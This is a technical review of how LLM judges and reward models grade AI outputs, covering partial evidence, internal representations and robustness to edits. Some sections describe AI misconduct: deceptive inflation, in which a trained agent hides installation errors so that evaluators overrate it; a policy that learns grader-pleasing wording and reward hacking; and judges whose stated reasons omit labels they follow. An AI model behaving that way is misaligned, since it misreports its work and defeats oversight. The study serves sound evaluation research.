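Lù and colleagues score judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid runs accepted and the share of mismatched runs rejected. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. One judge scored 49.1% when shown the instruction and just the final screenshot. It scored only 57.7% when shown the instruction and the full list of actions but no screenshots, because it accepted 181 of 273 mismatched runs.

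The main experiment compared two ways of supplying the evidence. A *direct* judge receives every screenshot in one prompt. An *agentic* judge works with files and tools, and chooses which screenshots to open. These are results for four of the models on the 528 hardest tasks, with the average number of screenshots that the agentic version opened across the whole benchmark:

| Model | Direct | Agentic | Screenshots opened |
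|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 30.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 6.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | 1.0 |

An agentic judge chooses which screenshots to open, and if it chooses poorly it can miss the decisive evidence, just as it would if a developer had withheld it. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gave the best result while opening about a tenth of the screenshots in a typical run. Gemini opened 30 but did less well. Gemma usually opened one, the minimum the prompt allowed, and did no better than chance.

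The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing, because direct judges received shrunken screenshots, sometimes four to an image, and the agentic tools differ in how they manage context. Qwen scored 71.6% with one set of tools and 51.2% with another.

Judges had particular trouble with unwanted side effects, where the agent does what the user asked and also something harmful. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, accepted a run in which the agent posted a project update to an organisation-wide channel without being asked to. GPT-5.5 correctly identified 24.1% of side effects, against 77.7% of failures to achieve the main goal, and every other agentic judge identified fewer side effects. These figures understate how often judges detected failures, because a judge earned credit only if it rejected the run and named the right type of failure. Still, a judge that looks for evidence of the requested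 result is unlikely to open the screenshot that shows an extra action.

The benchmark covers near misses by people, so it has none of the loops, crashes and gradual drift common in agents' failures. The researchers also didn't measure how well independent annotators agree on the labels.

### What a partial view rewards

Missing evidence hides faults and also makes the grader assume something about what it can't see. A policy can benefit if that assumption is generous. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the consequences for human evaluators whose comparisons train a reward model.

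In their model, a run s has a true value G(s), but the evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log. From it the evaluator forms a belief B, a probability for each run s′ that could have produced that observation, and values the run at the average:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all runs s′

The evaluator's choices between runs then follow the Bradley-Terry model, with these apparent values as the scores. Standard training treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G. The best policy under this reward model maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over its runs, instead of J, the average of G.

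Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's mistakes into two parts. The *overestimation error* E⁺ is the average amount by which runs look better than they are, counting runs that look worse as zero. The *underestimation error* E⁻ is the reverse. It follows that, for any policy π,

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, assuming that neither is best on the other's measure. The left side is therefore larger for the policy that looks best, so the right side must be larger too. This means that E⁺ is higher, E⁻ is lower, or both. The researchers call the increase in E⁺ *deceptive inflation*, because the policy gains by looking better than it is. They call the decrease in E⁻ *overjustification*, because the policy gives up real value to make its good work visible.

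Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 and skipping it is worth 0. A failure is worth −2 if the log records it and −4 if the agent hides it, since the user then doesn't know to fix it. An empty log could mean that the agent skipped the installation or that it hid a failure. An evaluator who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10% values an empty log at −0.4, which is higher than the −2 for a log that shows the error.

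If half of all attempts fail, honest logging is worth (6 − 2) / 2 = 2, and the evaluator values it correctly. Hiding errors is worth (6 − 4) / 2 = 1, but the evaluator values it at (6 − 0.4) / 2 = 2.8, so training favours hiding them. An evaluator who put the chance of a hidden failure above 50% would remove this incentive. Lang and colleagues calculated similar thresholds for their own version of the example, and in simulation the trained agent switched behaviour exactly where they predicted.

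A suspicious evaluator can also teach the agent bad behavior. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the user dislikes. If the evaluator takes the missing trace to mean that the agent did nothing, the agent learns to turn on detailed logging anyway.

The theorem covers fully trained policies, unlimited data and observations that contain no randomness, so it gives the direction of the error but not its size. It applies beyond human evaluators, because the identity above holds for any score, including an LLM judge's, that is on the same scale as the true value. The partial view explains why the score is wrong, but the score need not be wrong on average. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how often the policy hides its failures would value the policy correctly even without seeing the log.

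Lang and colleagues prove that telling the training algorithm what the evaluator can see and what it believes may not be enough to fix the problem. If two outcomes always look the same to the evaluator, its comparisons determine only the average of their values, weighted by how likely it thinks each outcome is, and many different pairs of values have the same average. The researchers tried the corrected method on four small test cases where standard training chose the wrong policy. It chose the right policy in three, but they attributed one of those successes to luck. They also assumed that the evaluator's beliefs were known exactly, which is unrealistic when the evaluator is a person.

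### What a fuller view adds and costs

The other remedy is to show the grader more. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) found that later steps can change the meaning of earlier ones. In one example, a judge scored the individual actions of an agent that had to heat a mug. The judge gave the action of opening the microwave 0.20 when it saw the run only up to that point, and 0.76 when it saw the whole run.

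Even a complete record of a run may not show the state in which the agent left the computer. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restored that state and let judges inspect it with tools. On 516 runs involving web research, files, databases and office documents, this raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. GPT-5 mini's score rose by 31 points on slide presentations but by less than 2 on databases.

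Such checks are slow and expensive. Mohammadi's step-checking judge took 10.4 seconds per run, three times as long as the reply-only judge. In the experiment by Lù and colleagues, GPT-5.5 used about 514,000 input tokens and cost $0.40 per run. That is affordable for an occasional evaluation, but grading a million attempts during training would cost $400,000 at that rate.

For some tasks, the extra evidence improves accuracy much less. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested judges on 931 runs by smartphone agents. With only the final screenshot, four models agreed with human labels on 80.5% to 85.5% of runs, and up to 48 screenshots added about 2 to 7 points. The final screen was useless in the desktop benchmark because failures there are near misses in long tasks, whereas a failed phone task more often ends on a screen that is visibly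 wrong. More elaborate processing didn't help. One method that examined every screenshot in a separate call used 20 times as many tokens as a simple prompt and was 3 points less accurate.

More evidence can also make a judge less accurate, by making the decisive step harder to find among hundreds of irrelevant ones. GPT-5.5's 12-point improvement when it chose its own screenshots fits this explanation, but Qwen's 7-point loss does not. Wang and colleagues found that, on a fixed budget of pixels, GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 90.8% with up to 48 screenshots to 86.7% with up to 192 smaller ones. The judge probably lost accuracy because it couldn't read the smaller images, not because it saw more of them. Only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots, so in nearly every case it saw the same images with a quarter of the pixels.

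Shi and colleagues varied what judges could see of office documents. Screenshots plus a text description of everything on the screen worked best for spreadsheets, but screenshots alone worked better for word-processing tasks. The researchers suggest that the extra text was redundant and distracted the judge.

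## What a reward model's internal representation keeps

A standard reward model receives the whole response, which may be a thousand tokens long, and computes its score by applying a linear head to the vector at the last token. That vector has room for far more detail than the score uses. The score is limited less by the vector's size than by which details training makes available to the linear head.

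### How much fits into one vector

The head reduces the vector h to a single score. If h has 4,096 numbers, it can change in 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to the head's weights w without affecting the score.

A more complex head doesn't remove the dependence on one vector. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a reward model whose head is a small two-layer network that reads only the vector at each response's last token. The justification is that the last token can draw on every token before it, so information from the whole response can reach the vector, though it may not.

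In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different texts almost never produce the same last-token vector. They treated the squared distance between the two texts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because this function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with zero volume. They ruled out the first case by constructing weights that give the two texts different vectors. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and so do the weights that gradient descent reaches from them. They also made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two texts with the same vector.

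Exact ties between scores are therefore almost impossible too, because two different vectors get the same score only if w is exactly perpendicular to their difference. In exact arithmetic, a reward model with a linear head is hardly ever coarse in the strict sense. But this helps little in practice. The theorem gives no minimum distance, so a true answer could score 3.2000 and a false one 3.2001.

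Computers also round numbers, which the theorem doesn't account for. At 16 bits per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers holds 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so the vector can't have a different value for every possible text longer than about 3,900 tokens. Real text is predictable and needs fewer bits, so this limit probably matters little for ordinary responses. Recovering the text from the vector is harder. Nikolaou and colleagues can reconstruct a text exactly, but their method uses the vectors at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last position's vector alone to future work.

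### Where the preference forms

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) examined the internal representations of two open reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, each with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Nadaf used about 695 preference pairs per model, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. Each layer adds something to the last token's vector, so Nadaf applied w to the vector after every layer and measured the depth at which the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses first reached half its final size.

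In Skywork this happened about 90% of the way through the network for all four qualities. In ArmoRM it happened earlier, between 64% and 78% on average, and varied much more from pair to pair. The ArmoRM figures are less reliable because the model combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt, while Nadaf used the unweighted average of their directions in place of w.

When a gap between two responses appears along w only in late layers, earlier layers may already hold the difference in directions orthogonal to w. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. Its reward model, SARM, discards the upper half of a Llama 3 network and scores responses from the last token's vector at the halfway point. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of reward models, against 71.8 for the full-depth Skywork model.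 Since the researchers retrained the lower half, the result doesn't prove that Skywork's own halfway vector would do as well.

SARM also has a much narrower bottleneck than an ordinary reward model. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns to rebuild a vector from a small number of features, chosen from a large collection. In the larger SARM the collection has 65,536 features, and only the 192 most active ones count for any response. The score is their weighted sum:

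r = Σ zᵢ · wᵢ

Here zᵢ is how active feature i is and wᵢ is its learned weight. A change that affects only features outside the top 192 does not change the score. The high benchmark result suggests that discarding this information does little harm on typical preference pairs, provided the features are good. When a randomly initialised layer of the same size replaced the pretrained encoder, the benchmark score fell to 68.4.

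Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each feature from texts that activate it. A feature for calculations and programming has a positive weight, and one for harmful advice has a negative weight. Multiplying the weight of a safety feature by a constant raised the scores of safe responses to safety prompts and left other scores almost unchanged. But most of the descriptions only name topics. A feature that responds to calculations could respond equally to correct and incorrect ones, and the researchers didn't test whether it does. The descriptions are also imprecise. For example, one of the texts that activate the "ethical considerations" feature is a routine offer to answer more questions.

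### Contributions and causes

Nadaf also asked which parts of the network produce the score. The final vector is the sum of the initial embedding and the outputs of 64 components, an attention block and a feed-forward block in each layer. The score therefore splits exactly into their separate contributions:

r = w · h_embed + Σ w · cᵢ + b

This split is called *linear attribution*. To test whether components with large contributions also have large causal effects on the score, Nadaf used *activation patching*, which replaces one component's output with its output on the other response in the pair and reruns the rest of the network. The mean rank correlation between the size of a component's contribution and how much patching it changed the score was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

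On one Skywork helpfulness pair, the last layer's feed-forward block made the largest contribution (5.60 points), but patching the first layer's block had the largest effect (30.31 points). Nadaf's explanation is that other components can compensate for a late block, while everything downstream depends on the early ones. But the 30.31-point effect is nearly five times the average gap between preferred and rejected responses on helpfulness (6.4), so the patch may have put the network into a state that no real text produces.

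The correlations come from only three pairs per model, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, although the depth measurements used all 695 pairs. These correlations are a good reason not to infer causes from an attribution chart, but they don't identify any difference between responses that either model misses.

In a further experiment, Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts, including agreement, verbosity and hedging, and measured each one's cosine with w. The cosines ran from 0.245 to 0.340 in Skywork, while none exceeded 0.080 in ArmoRM. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so moving along any of the six directions changes Skywork's score much more than a random change of the same size would. But confidence and hedging are near opposites and both raise Skywork's score, so the extracted directions probably share something besides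 the concepts themselves.

Adding a concept's direction to Skywork's internal vector raised the score linearly. For all six concepts, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between the direction and the reward head's weights. A linear head would produce this pattern for any direction added just before it, whether or not the direction represented a concept. Nadaf still takes the linear increase as strong evidence that the model represents the concept linearly.

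### Scores before the last token

The clearest evidence that training determines what the head can read is in Nikulkov's *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). Nikulkov trained seven standard reward models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and compared their scores at the middle and last tokens of each response. The last-token scores favored the preferred response in 83.9% to 93.5% of pairs, but the middle-token scores did so in only 48.0% to 60.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Standard training uses only the last-token score, so nothing makes the earlier scores meaningful.

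Nikulkov's alternative, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, trains the score after the first k tokens of a response to predict the final score:

r(x, y₁…yₖ) = E[r(x, y) | x, y₁…yₖ]

If half of the likely continuations from a token would end with a score of 4 and half with −2, the score at that token should be their average, 1. Two extra loss terms encourage this. One pulls each intermediate score towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the score at the next token. The architecture and the preference data stay the same.

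Accuracy at the middle token rose to between 57.6% and 88.9%, and the largest models did best. When a response to a request for Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8, the retrained model's score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct numbers followed. The standard model's scores fluctuated throughout.

The first half of a response often contains enough evidence to predict which response people prefer, but standard training leaves that evidence unreadable at that point in the response. The final score may still use it. If the score ignored the first half, making the early evidence readable should have improved accuracy at the last token, but that accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points in either direction. The preference pairs might not test the details that the final vector loses, and no response was longer than 1,024 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about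 long documents.

Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, argue that relying on the last token creates a bottleneck. They say its vector reflects a wrong conclusion well but often doesn't reflect earlier flaws, while an average over all the tokens captures general qualities but dilutes local ones. They trained both versions on the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and each scored 67.3 on RM-Bench, a test of pairwise judging. The average did better on safety (82.6 against 79.9) and the last token did better on chat (63.0 against 60.6). This comparison shows that the choice of vector matters for some tasks. It doesn't show that one vector is too few, because the average is also a single vector.

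The full system combines three vectors (from the last token, the plain average and a learned weighted average) and scored 71.1. It first refines the representations with three added transformer blocks, so we can't attribute the gain to the extra vectors alone.

### What probes recover from the vector

Probes can test what information the last-token vector contains, whether or not w uses it. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built the benchmark MRMBench for this purpose. They freeze a reward model, train a linear classifier on its last-token vectors, and check how well the classifier predicts labels for six qualities. In the easier version, each quality has two classes, such as harmful and harmless.

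On average, the probe scored 79.6% on GPM, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, and 75.2% on a baseline reward model built on the same language model with open-source preference data. Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models effectively capture human preferences. The individual results support something narrower:

| Quality | Llama 3.1 8B baseline | GPM 8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
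| Harmlessness | 80.4% | 90.9% | 54.5% |
| Helpfulness | 66.3% | 71.1% | 71.7% |
| Correctness | 69.4% | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| Coherence | 67.0% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| Complexity | 89.1% | 91.1% | 90.9% |
| Verbosity | 79.1% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Average | 75.2% | 79.6% | 74.4% |

The last column probably shows the score of a probe that always gives the most common label. On harmlessness, RM-Gemma-2B scores 54.5% with two classes and 45.5% with three. These add up to 100%, as they would if its probe called everything harmful in one test and everything harmless in the other. UltraRM-13B, a much larger model, has the same two-class harmlessness score and the same average.

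If this reading is right, GPM clearly beats a constant answer only on harmlessness. That result is good evidence that its vector contains information about harmlessness in a form a linear classifier can read. GPM and the Llama baseline both had reward training, so the gap between them doesn't show what such training adds. On the other five qualities, GPM is within three points of the constant answer, so the benchmark gives little evidence that its vector encodes correctness or helpfulness. The information may still be there, because a linear classifier can miss it if it is stored in a more complicated form.

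A successful probe would not show whether the score uses what the probe found, because the probe's classifier learns its own directions without using w. Wang and colleagues found that probe accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the quality of policies trained with ten of their own reward models. But those reward models differed in size and in the amount of preference data, from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons, and either factor could improve the probe results and the policies independently of each other.

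*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) gives better evidence that a language model's internal representations hold separate information about several qualities. It describes five scoring heads, one for each quality, trained on one frozen model. After the analysis removed what each quality shared with the other four, each head's predictions still correlated with its own labels at 0.59 to 0.79. The heads took input from several layers and used averages over the answer's tokens as well as vectors from the end of the text, so the result doesn't show that a single vector would have been enough.

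### When a summary beats the tokens

Keeping more detail about the text can make a reward model worse. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the standard design, which they call *explicit*, with an *implicit* reward model that has no head. The implicit model scores a response by how much more probable it has become than under a reference model:

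r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so this score depends directly on the exact words. Razin and colleagues worked out how training on one preference pair affects the score of another response. For an explicit model whose internal vectors stay fixed, the change is proportional to

h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

Suppose the chosen response has the vector (1, 0) and the rejected one (0, 1). The score of a paraphrase of the chosen response with the vector (0.9, 0.1) rises by 0.8, even if the two share no words. In an implicit reward model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share, so raising the score of one sentence can lower the score of its paraphrase.

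Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts asking whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. The explicit models also ranked paraphrases perfectly, but the implicit models ranked them correctly only about 2% of the time, far worse than chance.

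The advantage was smaller on realistic data, and in one case it reversed. The researchers trained both designs on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using either general chat or mathematics. These are the average accuracies:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
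| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

A summary helps when it groups responses that say the same thing in different words, because these usually deserve similar scores. But it can also give a true sentence and a false one nearly the same vector, and then training that raises the score of one also raises the score of the other. The explicit design did worse on mathematics and code after chat training, so it doesn't always generalise better. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

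Training explicit models on the vectors at every token didn't explain the difference between the designs, so the implicit models' weakness seems to come from their dependence on particular words, not from reading more positions.

In one experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter explicit reward model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Given a valid route and an invalid ordering of the same points, the model chose the valid route 98.0% of the time on new examples. This shows that a one-vector reward model can learn to check a strict structural rule when the training pairs depend on it. An invalid ordering can fail at one step or at many, so this accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model would catch a single bad step.

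## Which changes to an output change its score

Editing an output and scoring it again is a direct way to find out which differences affect a grader's score. The score should fall if the edit makes the substance worse, for example by replacing a correct date with a wrong one, and should stay about the same if the edit changes only the wording or layout. A grader can pass either test and fail the other, so both are needed.

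Most studies use pairs of responses, because a reward model's score means little by itself. Researchers edit one response or both, then check whether the grader still ranks the better one higher.

### Errors planted in long responses

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, planted errors in long texts to test whether the text's length or the error's position makes the error harder to detect. They had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false statement or harmful content into one copy of each response, and a similar but true or harmless passage at the same point in another copy, so that an awkward insertion wouldn't reveal which copy was faulty.

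There was one insertion per 1,000 tokens. Each insertion seems to have made a separate pair, since 1 + 2 + … + 8 gives 36 positions, and 36 positions × 100 prompts × 2 kinds of error gives the test's total of 7,200 pairs.

Huang and colleagues tested how well one LLM judge, GPT-4o, and one trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, caught errors at different positions in responses of different lengths. GPT-4o did well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but generally missed more errors as responses got longer, especially errors in the middle. Length affected the reward model less, but the position of the error affected it a lot, and the model caught errors best near the end.

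They suggest that the reward model learned to concentrate on the end of the text because the two texts in a training pair share a prompt and differ only after it. Reading the score from the last token could have the same effect, as Miao and colleagues argued, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Newer models have replaced both of these graders. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports results by length for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On JudgeBench, a set of hard questions with checkable answers, the model chose correctly in 90.6% of the shortest third of pairs and 98.3% of the longest third. On RewardBench, its accuracy fell from 94.4% on the shortest pairs to 90.4% on the longest. Accuracy did not consistently fall with length, but these texts are much shorter than Huang's, with about five in six JudgeBench pairs fitting within 2,048 tokens, and the study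 did not vary where the errors were.

Full research reports are hard to judge for other reasons. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), gaps in knowledge and problems with sources account for over 30% of judges' wrong verdicts on English scientific reports, but under 10% on Chinese reports on other subjects. A judge that doesn't know a fact can miss an error about it anywhere in the text. The judges included DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are also old, so it is unclear whether a current frontier judge would miss an error in the middle of 8,000 tokens.

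### Rewording that changes the ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) edits pairs of outputs from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which output ranks higher. Some edits are ordinary, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others are deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of correct code and "good" to every line of faulty code.

They measured rankings because an edit can legitimately lower a score. Adding ten quotation marks to each side of a response makes it uglier without changing its meaning. If both responses get them, the better one should still score higher.

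Wu and colleagues' edits lowered the accuracy of all ten graders they tested, seven trained reward models and three generative ones. In the benchmark's mathematics pairs, every correct solution happens to put its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, one grader's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so part of its original accuracy came from recognising the format.

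They then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For a response y with a human rating s and a paraphrase y′, the loss is

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

With α = 10, the value they used, a one-point gap between a response and its paraphrase adds 10 to the loss. The table compares this model with one trained only on the ratings, before and after the edits:

| RewardBench category | Standard training | Paraphrase training |
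|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Paraphrase training made the model steadier under many kinds of edits, including kinds not in its training, but lowered its accuracy on the original pairs in every category. Some of the lost accuracy may have depended on accidental cues like the boxed answers. On safety, though, the standard model did better even after the edits, so the steadier model had probably stopped making some useful distinctions.

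The overall drops overstate how much ordinary rewording matters. One edit shifts every letter of the prompt 13 places in the alphabet, and a grader that fails on it may not have understood the question. With paraphrasing alone, the standard model dropped 5 to 7 points in three categories and 12 on safety. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and some may have changed the meaning slightly.

When each model picked the best of 64 responses, a Llama 3 judge preferred the steadier model's picks in up to 59% of cases. Llama 3 had also written the paraphrases used to train that model, so human readers would have been a better check.

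### Steady wording, unreliable reasoning

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, can be much steadier under rewording. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two 7-billion-parameter models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4o edited the solutions or the questions in eight ways. These are the average changes in score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

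| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| *Meaning unchanged* | | |
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| *Meaning changed* | | |
| Pair it with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
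| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these models detect fluent text and don't verify reasoning. This conclusion is too strong for Qwen, whose score collapsed when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. It fits Skywork better, but its small drops in score are hard to interpret. One inserted assumption, that two numbers are both greater than 20, may not affect the answer. The solutions also come from ProcessBench, which includes faulty reasoning, so some may have started with low scores that had little room to fall.

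The results for unrelated questions are also inconsistent. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch and that Qwen mostly misses it, but in their results the average score drops more with Qwen.

The grader's scores were steady on ordinary solutions, but not on solutions from a policy that had learned to write for the grader. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy on competition problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model as its only source of reward. The policy's average score on new problems rose from 0.246 to 0.641, then fell to 0.472 when they rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. So 43% of the gain depended on the wording. The other 57% didn't come from correct mathematics either, since the policy never solved more than about 4% of its training problems.

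Ordinary rephrasing only samples ways people might word a solution, whereas training searches for wordings the grader overrates. The comparison isn't exact, because the rewording test used the larger Skywork model, and model size mattered in another test. There, an optimised 100-token string raised the small model's average score on eight new flawed solutions from 0.305 to 0.924, but the same method raised the larger model's only from 0.320 to 0.377.

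With Qwen as the grader, the policy learned to write a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. Qwen was trained to find the first wrong step, and this answer, which scored 1.0, contains none.

### Labels that judges follow but rarely mention

Reading an LLM judge's written reasons might be an easier way for a developer to see which differences mattered, if those reasons can be trusted. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can be. They gave six judges 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. After each pair, they added made-up labels for the two responses, such as a sentence dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels.

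They measured how much more often a judge chose the first response when it had the favoured label than when the second response had it. If a judge picks the first response 65% of the time with the label "2025" and 35% of the time with "1950", the shift is 30 points. They also counted how often the judge mentioned the label in its reasons. The table gives the shift for three judges, with the share of explanations that mention the label in brackets:

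| Favoured label | Judge | Factual explanations | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025, not 1950 | GPT-4o | 30 (0%) | 16 (0%) |
| | Claude 3 Haiku | 37 (0%) | 71 (0%) |
| | Qwen3 235B | 32 (57%) | 29 (5%) |
| By a human, not a language model | GPT-4o | 6 (0%) | 16 (0%) |
| | Claude 3 Haiku | 6 (0%) | 25 (0%) |
| | Qwen3 235B | 7 (2%) | 25 (0%) |
| By an educated author | GPT-4o | 14 (2.5%) | 8 (1.5%) |
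| | Claude 3 Haiku | 32 (3%) | 65 (1.5%) |
| | Qwen3 235B | 51 (76%) | 74 (13%) |

Some of these preferences are defensible. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, and a reader who knew nothing else would choose the newer one. That argument is much weaker for short stories, yet Claude 3 Haiku relied on the date most heavily when judging them. A developer who read only the reasons it gave would not have known that it used the date.

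A judge mentioning a label isn't good evidence that the label influenced its choice. Qwen3 referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on factual explanations, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Gender labels also had little net effect on any judge. But the net shift could hide real effects. If ten verdicts flip towards "male" and ten flip towards "female", the shift is zero even though the label changed 20 verdicts.

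The prompt also made honest reasons less likely. It listed the verdict before the explanation and asked for only a brief explanation, so the judges probably named a winner before writing any reasons. All six judges are old by the standards of late 2026. A newer judge that reasons before choosing might mention the labels more often, or ignore them.

### Subtle errors against polish

Unlike a label, polish is part of the response, so a grader has to read it along with the substance. RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests graders on pairs in which the worse response can be the more polished one. It starts with a good and a bad response to the same prompt, often differing by a subtle error. A language model rewrites each one so that it exists in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings and lists. Pairing every version of the good response with every version of the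 bad one gives nine comparisons.

In the three *easy* comparisons, the better response is more elaborate. In the three *normal* ones, both responses have the same style. In the three *hard* ones, the worse response is more elaborate, so a grader that always scores the more elaborate response higher gets all three wrong.

Some recent graders do well even on the hard comparisons:

| Grader | Easy | Normal | Hard |
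|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model on Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| JEV | 89% | 85.4% | 76.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 91.8% | 90.1% |

The first row comes from *Patterning in Practice*, in which Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a standard reward model on a public preference dataset. The others come from Li and colleagues, who used a sample of 500 prompts. The two rounded figures are averages of their per-subject results. JEV is a commercial judge that returns only a verdict and its probabilities, with no written reasoning. Li and colleagues also tested a newer trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, which scored 70.6% on the hard comparisons.

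The Gemma reward model did worse than chance when the answer with the error was more polished, so polish usually outweighed the error. For GPT-6, polish made almost no difference overall, but in chat it scored 86.8% when the styles matched and 77.4% when the worse answer was more elaborate. In mathematics it scored over 96% in both cases.

JEV trailed GPT-6 by 23 points on hard mathematics comparisons and by 22 on hard code comparisons, but it did as well as GPT-6 on requests that a model should refuse. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a judge can tell which answer is better just by reading or has to work it out. On RewardBench's code pairs, where the bugs are visible, both judges scored at least 99%. On JudgeBench's programming problems, where a judge has to trace what the code does, JEV scored 76.2% and GPT-6 97.6%.

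Newer judges have made old RM-Bench results a poor guide to what graders can do, but those results remain relevant to the small, cheap graders common in training. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, 1,000 judgments cost about $12 with GPT-6 and 4 cents with JEV.

### What it costs to remove a preference for polish

Wang and colleagues tried to correct the Gemma reward model by changing how much each training pair counts. They began by sampling many slightly different versions of the trained model's weights. From one version to the next, the loss on any training pair varies a little, and so does the loss on the hard comparisons. If the two losses rise and fall together, giving that pair more weight in training should lower the loss on the hard comparisons. The estimated effect is the pair's *susceptibility*:

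χ = −Cov(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

A negative χ means that extra weight on the pair should lower the benchmark loss. Wang and colleagues estimated χ for 74,508 pairs and all three kinds of comparison. They aimed to raise the loss on easy comparisons, lower it on hard ones and lower it slightly on normal ones. They used the susceptibilities to calculate the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should move the losses in those proportions, and trained a new model on the reweighted pairs. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the 5.3% of pairs whose weight came out negative.

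Accuracy on the hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, and on the easy ones it fell from 87.6% to 73.6%:

| Subject | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
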